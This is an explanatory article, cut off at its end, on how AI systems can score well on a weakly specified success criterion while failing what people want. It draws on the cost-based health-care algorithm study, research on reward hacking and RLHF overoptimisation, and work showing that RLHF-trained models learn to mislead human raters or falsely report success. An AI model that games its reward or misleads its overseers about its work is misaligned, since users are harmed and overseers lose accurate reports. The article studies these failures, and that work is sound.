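# Undetected failure of AI systems under a weakly specified success criterion, and how far feedback can repair it

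## What is a weakly specified success criterion, and when is a failure under it silent?

An AI system can score well on the measure used to train or judge it and still fail at what people wanted from it. Designers seldom have a direct measure of what they want, such as a patient's need for care or the correctness of a program, so they settle for something they can count, like a cost, a set of tests or a rating. When this proxy differs from what they want, the system can fail without anyone noticing. Versions of this problem are called label bias in statistics, Goodhart's law in economics, and reward hacking or specification gaming in AI research. Feedback can reveal such a failure and lead people to revise the measure, provided it reaches someone with the power to do so.

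### A health-care tool that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems rely on software to choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records, which is access that outside researchers almost never get.

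That quantity was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which the tool predicted from a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race). The hospital in the study used the prediction as a risk score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

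Cost seemed a sensible choice. Insurers record it well, sicker people cost more on average, and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools of this kind, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The tool predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who looked for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual cost would have found almost no evidence of it.

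The researchers compared the scores with health instead. They counted the active chronic conditions of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory values and blood pressure also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with equal scores. This difference arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even a tool that forecast cost perfectly would have reproduced the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower costs to barriers such as transport and child care, and to distrust and discrimination in the medical encounter.

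To gauge the size of the effect, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new predictors that differed only in the label, the outcome to predict. The results below are for the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

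| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three labels would have been defensible in a planning meeting, and yet the choice nearly doubled the Black share of the group. (The 26.7% here and the 46.5% above do not measure the same thing. The simulation used illnesses already on record and swapped patients until the margins matched, whereas a working predictor has to forecast.)

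The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and also found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, an excess of 48,772. Together they then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a large improvement from a small change, but it was measured on stored records, not on how patients fared under a revised tool.

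The maker, identified as Optum in a news report in the AI Incident Database (a public archive of harms involving AI), disputed part of the criticism. It called the study's conclusion "misleading" because, it said, the cost model was only one input and the doctor's expertise mattered most. In the study, doctors corrected only a little of the bias, at least in this one hospital, where administrative rules also shaped enrolment. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. According to another report in the database, New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the tool or produce evidence against the study.

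Other work has since used the method. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own risk models under a definition of bias drawn from the study and found no sign of bias. This is some evidence, but the firm was evaluating its own product. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of a tool called AEquity, reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least distorted of the three labels.

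*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained on a stand-in label, extra input data can improve its prediction of the stand-in while worsening its prediction of the real outcome, although developers commonly assume that more data can only help. The paper's main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests and only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same arrest record. If neighbourhood has little to do with criminal behaviour itself, that person is also more likely than the other to be arrested again but less likely to commit another crime. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its forecast of arrests but worsens its forecast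 of crime.

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the stand-in, X the inputs already in the model and Z a further input that the model would use linearly. If Z and Y′ are correlated among people with the same X, while Z and Y are uncorrelated or correlated with the opposite sign, then leaving Z out gives a smaller mean squared error on Y. Nobody observes true offending, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate it. Their arrest data therefore show that adding an input can make predictions of the true outcome worse, but not how often this happens. A developer usually cannot observe Y either, and so cannot check the condition directly and sees only that adding Z improves accuracy on Y′.

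### The terms

The *intended objective* is what designers or users want from a system, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the hospital, the objective was to get extra care to the patients who needed it most. The *success criterion* is the measurable stand-in that people use to train or judge the system, which here was the accuracy of its cost forecasts. A criterion is *weakly specified* if the system can satisfy it while failing the intended objective. For example, giving a low score to a very sick patient with small bills fully satisfied the cost criterion. A weakly specified criterion can still be precise, like this one, which was measured in dollars.

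A *silent failure* is a failure to meet the intended objective that none of the checks in use detects. The health-care tool had passed several checks. Its forecasts were accurate, its inputs left out race, and doctors reviewed many of the patients it flagged. Obermeyer later said, in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, that neither the manufacturer nor the hospitals, doctors or patients had caught the problem. Whether a failure is silent depends as much on the checks as on the failure itself. The patients' chronic conditions were in the hospital's electronic records all along, and the failure stopped being silent once somebody compared them with the scores. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer asked developers to run basic audits, including one for "parity of predictions", before a product reaches patients.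 This tool would have passed a parity audit on cost, so the audit has to compare the scores with something closer to need.

A *feedback channel* is the route by which information about results reaches those who can change the criterion. A doctor who enrolled a patient despite a low score corrected one decision but did not change the label. The researchers' message to the manufacturer opened a feedback channel, because the manufacturer could change the label. *Recalibration* is revising the success criterion in response to feedback so that high scores again go with the intended results. Statisticians call a predictor well calibrated when its forecasts match the outcomes it forecasts. The cost model was well calibrated across races in that sense from the beginning, but it still needed recalibration in the sense used here.

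### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and RLHF

The best-known saying about stand-ins is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the Bank of England's attempts to steer the economy by the money supply, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers put pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The law describes a failure that happens under pressure, and mathematical versions distinguish several ways it can happen. The cost label, by contrast, was already a biased measure of illness before anyone selected patients by it, and selection turned that bias into decisions about care.

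Reward hacking is scoring well on the success criterion through behaviour that defeats the criterion's purpose. Researchers have met it mostly in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring a higher numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour, many told first-hand by the scientists involved. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it appear successful. The paper also gives a hypothetical example in which a cleaning robot, rewarded for reducing visible clutter, may stuff things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. Because researchers chose the anecdotes for being surprising, they cannot show how common reward hacking is, but they do show that it occurs in ordinary research that wasn't designed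 to find it. The health-care tool forecast exactly what its makers had asked it to forecast, which shows that a weak criterion can do harm even without reward hacking.

Many language models learn from a criterion that is itself a trained model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a *reward model* to give each answer a score r, so that differences between scores predict people's choices. Usually, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), which is one half when the scores are equal and close to 1 when a scores much higher than b. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. This method uses people's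 choices as a proxy for the quality of an answer, and the reward model's scores as a proxy for those choices. Raters may favour a confident answer whose errors they cannot spot, and the reward model's scores may be badly off for kinds of answer that no rater ever compared.

### Three causes of failure

A system may fail its users because its criterion is bad, because it didn't learn a good criterion, or because it learned the right thing but carried it out badly. People often confuse these causes because they look alike from outside. One can distinguish them by scoring the failing behaviour on the criterion, in the situation where the failure occurred.

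When the criterion is bad, the failing behaviour scores well. The health-care tool is an example, because its cost forecasts were accurate for the patients it passed over.

A robot rewarded for putting mugs in the sink, but trained only in kitchens where the sink is on the left, may learn to carry mugs to the left instead. In a kitchen with the stove on the left and the sink on the right, it will then put them on the stove, and the original criterion will mark this as a failure if anyone applies it there. Researchers call this misgeneralisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise lists poorly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation as separate sources of dangerous behaviour, neither of which requires ill will in the machine. In faulty execution, the simplest of the three, the robot heads for the sink but drops the mug on the way.

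Some failures are hard to attribute to either a bad criterion or a failure to learn a good one. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for hospital readmission models, classifies the cost label as "label bias" and a certain stroke model as "modeling bias". That model treated colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury as signs of stroke risk, though they mainly indicate that a person sees doctors often. This could be a failure to learn a good criterion, but part of the fault may also lie in the label, because a stroke enters the records only if somebody diagnoses it, and people who see doctors often receive more diagnoses.

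These failures need different repairs. Training in more varied kitchens will probably fix the robot that always turns left, and better engineering will probably fix the one that drops things, but more data of the same kind would not have fixed the cost label. The failures also differ in how easily they are detected. Applying the criterion again where the system now works exposes misgeneralisation and clumsy execution. If the criterion itself is bad, the system gets another good score and people become more confident in it.

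### When a difference amounts to a defect

Nearly every success criterion differs somehow from the intention behind it, and the difference alone proves nothing. Write V(a) for how well a behaviour a serves the intended objective, and C(a) for its score. For the criterion to steer a system wrong, there must be a bad behaviour a and a good behaviour b, both available to the system, such that V(a) < V(b) and yet C(a) > C(b). The criterion has to rank the bad one higher. (Where a criterion only passes or fails, a tie is enough to make it weak. If both behaviours pass, nothing in the criterion favours the good one, and the bad one may well take less effort.)

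The medical bills caused harm because they understated illness more for one group than for the other, which moved healthier patients ahead of sicker ones. If they had understated illness by a fifth for every patient, every score would have been wrong as a measure of illness, but the order of the patients would have stayed the same and the same people would have received places. Random error is also less harmful. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the stand-in differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra data generally improves the prediction of both, so the conventional advice to use all available data holds.

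Anyone who claims that a criterion is defective therefore needs to give an example of a behaviour that the system can produce and that scores higher than a better one. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar standard to a much larger claim, writing that research on specification errors can establish particular failure modes but does not by itself establish a probability of human extinction. The word "available" also matters, because a loophole beyond a system's abilities does no harm until a more capable system can exploit it. The same criterion then becomes weak, even though its wording hasn't changed.

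Strange behaviour is not in itself a sign of a defect either. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that broke with what players learn from childhood. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. According to David Silver of the DeepMind team, in an account reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Move 37 was brilliant and helped to win the game. Winning was both the criterion and the intention. The table compares this case with three others in which the criterion, the intention or both were not met.

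| | Intention met | Intention not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Criterion met** | AlphaGo plays Move 37 and wins | The health-care tool forecasts cost accurately and passes over sicker patients (**a silent failure, as long as no other check registers it**) |
| **Criterion not met** | A predictor of chronic conditions finds more of the illness and captures less of the cost | A cleaning robot breaks the mug and receives a negative reward |

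Failures like the broken mug are easy to notice because the score drops and somebody can look into it. In the marked cell at the top right, the score doesn't drop. If the system also reports that it has finished the job, the silent failure is a *false success*. The cell at the bottom left is also a problem, though an easy one to overlook. A developer who compared the hospital's possible predictors only by how much spending they captured would have kept the one that captured 16.5% and thrown out the one that found more of the sick.

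## How does optimisation widen a small gap between criterion and intention?

The hospital's cost label was biased before anyone used it to select patients. Other criteria are nearly right for a system's ordinary behaviour but go wrong because people select so hard for high scores. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard they select. They may draw many answers from a model and keep the one that scores best, or train the model for thousands of steps to score higher. Whether this helps or hurts depends largely on what kind of error separates the score from what people want.

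### Selecting on a score that contains error

Let V again be a behaviour's true value, and let its score be U = V + X, where X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with mean 0, V with variance 1 and X with variance s². We want to find the expected true value of a behaviour that scored u.

Look for a number c that makes V − cU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is 1, because the error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of U is 1 + s². The covariance of V − cU with U is therefore 1 − c(1 + s²), which is zero when c = 1/(1 + s²). For variables that are jointly Gaussian, no correlation means independence, so the expected value of V − cU stays at 0 whatever the score was. Hence

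E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + s²).

With s² = 1, half of any score is error on average. If someone draws 100 behaviours and keeps the highest scorer, its score will average about 3.55 and its true value about 1.77. With 10,000 draws, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. The gap between score and true value grows from 1.77 to 2.72, so anyone who takes the score at face value overestimates the true value by more. But the true value also rises, and in this model more selection never lowers it on average.

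Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version and conclude that true value would always rise with the score if this were the only kind of error. In their experiments, true value rose and then fell, so there must have been some other kind of error.

One candidate is an error with heavier tails, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, V could stay as it was while the error is never below 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. People now accept only behaviours that score at least t, so a behaviour of true value v passes if its error is at least t − v. At t = 10, with the bell-curve error, a good behaviour (v = 2) is about 80 million times as likely to pass as an average one (v = 0). With the heavy-tailed error, it is only (10/8)³, or about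 2, times as likely. At t = 100, this ratio falls to (100/98)³, or about 1.06. As t rises further, the ratio tends to 1. Almost all the behaviours that pass then do so because of an unusually large error, so they are nearly a random sample with respect to V.

| Threshold t | Expected true value, bell-curve error (s² = 1) | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
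| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

For large t, the expected true value (last column) is roughly 3/t, while the average score of the accepted behaviours is roughly 1.5t. As t grows, the score rises without limit and the true value falls back towards 0, the value expected from choosing at random. Mild selection still helps, since the expected true value at t = 3 is well above 0. The later stage, in which the score keeps rising while the true value falls, is called *overoptimisation*.

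Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this limit for a wide class of independent errors whose tails are sufficiently heavier than those of V. But they also prove that selecting harder raises the expected true value without bound if V has no upper bound and the error is independent with light enough tails.

### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour serves to contain errors in the reward model. The reward model learned from answers that the starting model produced, so its scores should be most reliable for answers of that sort. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. If Q(x) is the probability that the starting policy (the system's rule for choosing outputs) produces output x, and P(x) is the probability under the trained policy, then

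KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with natural logarithms, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies agree. A policy that drops half of its former outputs and doubles the probability of the rest has moved log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Training then maximises the expected score minus β times the KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty offers no guarantee when scores are heavy-tailed. KL weights each change by the output's new probability, so making an extremely rare output much more common adds almost nothing to the KL if the output remains rare. With the 1/x³ error from above, the starting policy produces an error above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. Errors in that range average 15,000, so if the trained policy produces one in every thousand outputs, the average score rises by about 15 with a KL of only about 0.02 nats. With errors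 above a million, produced once in 100,000 outputs, the gain is the same and the KL falls to about 0.0003 nats. A policy can reach any average score within any KL allowance by producing even larger errors even less often. If V itself has light tails, such a small KL leaves V's average almost unchanged.

Such policies exist, but training need not find them, because other policies also score highly. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both grow during training, perhaps with true value growing as well. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores mostly resembled a bell curve. When they searched for token sequences with extreme scores, they found only very improbable ones. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would increase its KL by more than 13 nats but raise its average score by less than 0.03. The search covered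 a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the two models had only 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, but on this evidence heavy tails are probably not the usual reason reward models fail.

Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and true value depend on each other. They give a neat example in which V follows the standard bell curve and the error is zero except for middling outputs, those with V between −1 and 1, where it has a standard deviation of 2. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet an output that scores 8 is either a miracle of quality or a middling output with a lucky error, and the second is vastly more common. The expected true value of the top scorers therefore stalls, however high the score. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling outputs.)

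Capping the score would remove a heavy tail, but sometimes the tail reflects real outcomes that training should distinguish. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, and if developers cap the reward of a trading system, training no longer penalises a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### The overoptimisation law of 2022

Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimisation in language models but had seldom measured it, because human comparisons are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, optimised a language model against these smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

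They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one, which moves the policy by KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning the language model itself changes, step by step. Let d be the square root of the KL. (The root is a natural scale here, since the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.) For best-of-n, the gold score followed

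true reward = d(a − b·d),

where a is the initial rate of gain and b measures how quickly errors in the reward model eat into it. Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 as an illustration. True reward peaks at d = a/2b = 2, where it equals 1. That is a KL of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone, but getting there takes a KL of 16 nats and about 24 million samples. Someone who drew 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, would still have about two-thirds of the peak gain under these values.

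For reinforcement learning, the fitted form was d(a − b·log d). It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The researchers point out that the form cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so distances under the two methods are not comparable. It can also move much further from the initial policy, because each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

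Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law with data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and so did more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the starting model, and it acted much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

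Later work has mostly extended the law. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as a stand-in for true performance, and these again fitted the reinforcement-learning form. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form, fitted about as well, so the results give little reason to prefer the form with the logarithm. Performance still rose and then fell as d increased, even without an explicit reward model to exploit.

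Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

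σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With a budget of K nats, optimisation can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K draws. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed that of the best suitable response among those 2M. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation cannot increase true reward and may well reduce it.

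They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew in line with √log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. (Plain log M reached 99.0%, so the exact form is open to doubt.) Growth this slow is bad news for anyone who hopes to buy safety with more data of the same kind, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. And the model is a generous one. Its raters may be noisy, but they prefer the better response on average, so it covers mistakes that come from scarce data and leaves out raters who reliably prefer the wrong thing. (Its set-up resembles one that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy used in 2026 to bound the information needed to avoid catastrophe.)

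### Slight errors that reverse the ranking

The failures described so far came from rare errors or a shortage of data. A small, consistent error can also cause failure if the system can exploit it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a criterion that gives some credit for a means as if it were an end in itself.

The example has three states: a common state, a means state and an end state. An agent earns nothing in the common state, loses 1 in the means state, and earns a large reward M in the end state. From the common state, it reaches the means state with only a small probability ε at each step. From the means state it can move on to the end state or stay put, and from the end state it always returns to the common state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one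 in the means state and one in the end state, so it earns 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the criterion is right except that it gives the means +5 instead of −1. An agent that moves on scores (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 per step. One that stays at the means for ever scores 5 per step but truly earns −1, the worst average possible. Any score above 0.99 for the means makes staying score higher than moving on, so an error of about 2 points is enough, on a scale that runs to 100. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion between means and end, however slight, produces the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough.

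People's choices can also easily introduce this error. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. Standard reward learning explains choices by the rewards along the way and ignores what people expect to follow. Marklund and colleagues show that if people do look ahead, and compare single steps from the same state, even unlimited data teaches the system to reward a state for what people expect it to lead to, and so to treat means as ends. The theorem about disaster covers only the three-state example. They expect the same danger wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some poor but promising state is easy to stay in, but leave the general proof to later work.

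Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an even smaller example, without a sequence of steps. A language model has three possible answers to a request. The reward model's score for each answer is 0.6 times the answer's true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that raters happened to reward.

| Answer | Share at the start | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
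|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At the start, average acceptability is 0.743, and the score looks excellent because its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's share by e^(score/β) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. At β = 0.05, this mostly removes the second answer, and average acceptability rises to 0.86. Weaker penalties then lower it, to 0.78 at β = 0.01 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the third answer, which has an acceptability of 0.4, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is still only 3.9 nats.

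The third answer leads the first by only 0.02. Weak pressure acts on the large differences in score, which are real, and strong pressure acts on the small one at the top, which is spurious. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar reversal in a model whose criterion leaves out some of the attributes people care about.)

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) sets the strictest standard. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Hardly any proxy meets this standard when a system may choose any policy, including any randomised one, because either the proxy or the true reward must then be constant, or both must rank all policies alike.

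Expected return is linear because it adds up the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. Two linear functions that rank policies differently must differ on whether some small shift in probability is an improvement, and a system that can randomise can make that shift. In Gans's example, moving one percentage point from the first answer to the third raises the score by 0.0002 and lowers acceptability by 0.005. If the system could only give the first answer or the second, the same score would be unhackable, since it ranks those two correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for finite sets of policies. This result gives some reassurance about a system with few possible actions, but very little about a language model.

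A standard that nearly every criterion fails cannot help anyone choose between them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces, which is what designers usually have. It defines reward hacking as occurring when the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* considers every possible change of policy, whereas this test compares only those two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition from *Correlated Proxies* and describes it as the less strict of the two.

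Gans's score has a correlation of 0.88 but fails even the lenient test, because 0.4 is below 0.743. A high correlation at the start is therefore a reason to consider a proxy, but it does not guarantee that the proxy is safe to maximise. The correlation mainly reflects answers that the base policy gives often, so a developer who measures it learns little about the answers that the policy hardly ever gives, where the danger lies.

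The choice of distance also matters. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw's group found that a KL penalty on a system's actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in the states it visits instead. Penalising changes in states makes sense for a self-driving car, where a slight change in steering can put the car somewhere entirely different. But the heavy-tail result also holds for KL over visited states, so this proposal does not avoid it.

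### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

If some optimisation pressure helps and more of it hurts, developers need to know where to stop, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that they cannot. Drawing on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, the paper distinguishes a benign regime, in which optimisation stays useful, from a weak one, in which it becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does harm. Which regime applies seems to depend on whether the error has heavier tails than the true goal. But nobody can write the true goal of a general-purpose system as a formula, so nobody can know the tails of the error. The paper concludes that the strong regime is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

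In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues proposed a rule for stopping training while the true return is still rising. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function is an arrow, and a policy earns more the further it lies in the arrow's direction. If the designer knows that the true reward's arrow lies within an angle θ of the proxy's, then any training step at less than 90° − θ to the proxy's arrow is at less than 90° to the true one, so it must raise the true return. Early steps can follow the proxy closely, but once the policy reaches the boundary of what is achievable, it has to move along that boundary at an ever wider angle to the proxy. The rule is to stop before this angle exceeds 90° − θ. In Aouad and colleagues' similar summary of the account, the proxy and true reward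 diverge once optimisation pushes the policy onto a face of the boundary where the two disagree.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because θ itself depends on the true reward. Someone with no access to the true reward can neither bound θ nor know the tails, so Maier and colleagues are right to that extent. Most developers do have some access, however, because they can pay experts to grade a sample of outputs. They can then use the grades to estimate θ or to watch for the downturn. The successful prediction from 1,000 samples to 60,000 shows that one can learn a good deal about higher optimisation pressure from measurements at low pressure, at least when a gold model supplies as many grades as needed.

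Sampling can miss rare answers, though. If experts grade 50 answers from Gans's starting model, there is a 36% chance that the third answer is not among them, and the estimate will then be too favourable. Almost any sample would miss an answer that starts out with a probability of one in a million. A cautious designer can assume a larger θ, but then the rule stops training sooner and some real gains are lost.

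The claim that the strong regime is the default has weaker support. The theorems behind it cover only particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and the scores Kwa and colleagues measured were mostly light-tailed. Not knowing how heavy the tails are is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are heavy.

### Systems that do not maximise their criterion

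Much of the theory concerns policies that are optimal for a proxy, but real training does not produce such policies. Maier and colleagues themselves reject the belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They give three reasons why it fails: a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best solution, a finite sample of data misrepresents the world, and training stops before it has found the best solution available. One could therefore argue that results about perfect maximisers do not describe any system that will be built.

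The objection weakens some of the results, because the proof about means and ends and Laidlaw's test both concern the exact maximiser of the proxy. But harm can begin well short of the maximum. In the three-state example, an agent that stays on the means for 50 steps before moving on scores much less than one that stays for ever, but it has already lost two-thirds of the true reward. In Gans's example, acceptability falls below its starting level once the third answer makes up about 31% of the output. The humps that Gao and colleagues plotted for reinforcement learning came from actual training runs, which had all the imperfections on that list.

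Imperfect training gives people some protection, because a system that never finds the third answer cannot exploit it. Maier and colleagues suggest using this deliberately, by ending training early or restricting the model's capacity. But when a system falls short of the criterion's maximum, its errors don't tend to move it towards what people wanted. A model trained on too little data can depart from the criterion in a way that helps nobody, which adds a second error to the one already in the criterion. The protection also shrinks as AI improves, because better optimisers and larger networks come closer to the maximum of whatever criterion they are given, including its errors.

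## Why do failures under a weak criterion go unnoticed?

Overoptimisation would do little harm if someone noticed the true value starting to fall and stopped the training. Gao and colleagues could detect this fall in their experiments by using a gold model. Most developers have no gold model, and the checks they do have can miss a failure for several reasons, which often occur together.

### The same measure trains and checks the system

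Suppose developers select the behaviour with the highest score U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error, and then check it by scoring it with U again. The second score contains the same error, so the check doesn't reveal it. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, the highest-scoring of 100 behaviours scores 3.55 on average both times, twice its average true value.

A second instrument helps only as far as its errors differ from those of the first. Let it read U′ = V + X′, where X′ also follows a bell curve with variance s² and has correlation ρ with X. The covariance of U′ and U is then 1 + ρs², so by the same argument as before

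E[U′ | U = u] = u(1 + ρs²)/(1 + s²).

A score of u overstates the true value by us²/(1 + s²) on average, where s² is the variance of the measurement error divided by the variance of the true values. A second instrument reads lower than the first by only (1 − ρ) times that amount, where ρ is the correlation between the two instruments' errors. The drop equals the whole overstatement if the errors are uncorrelated, but only a fifth of it if ρ = 0.8. In that case, with s = 1, the best of 100 behaviours scores about 3.5 on the first instrument and 3.2 on the second, so the second reading seems to confirm the first.

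The health-care tool was an extreme case, because cost was used both to train it and to judge it. Language models are often both trained and judged on human opinion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that companies use votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers, to train, evaluate and advertise their models. In their own programming experiment, they rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. People who later judged programs agreed more closely with those two tests (a correlation of 0.59) than with the full set of about 34 (0.49). A human check on that model would therefore have shared part of the error in its reward. Developers who read a few outputs themselves will usually catch gibberish, but they can miss the same mistakes as other human raters.

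### Agents that report success

A language model working as an *agent* carries out tasks by calling software tools, and usually finishes by reporting how the task went. Reading this report is easier than checking what the agent did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' reports with their actions in two large collections of test runs.

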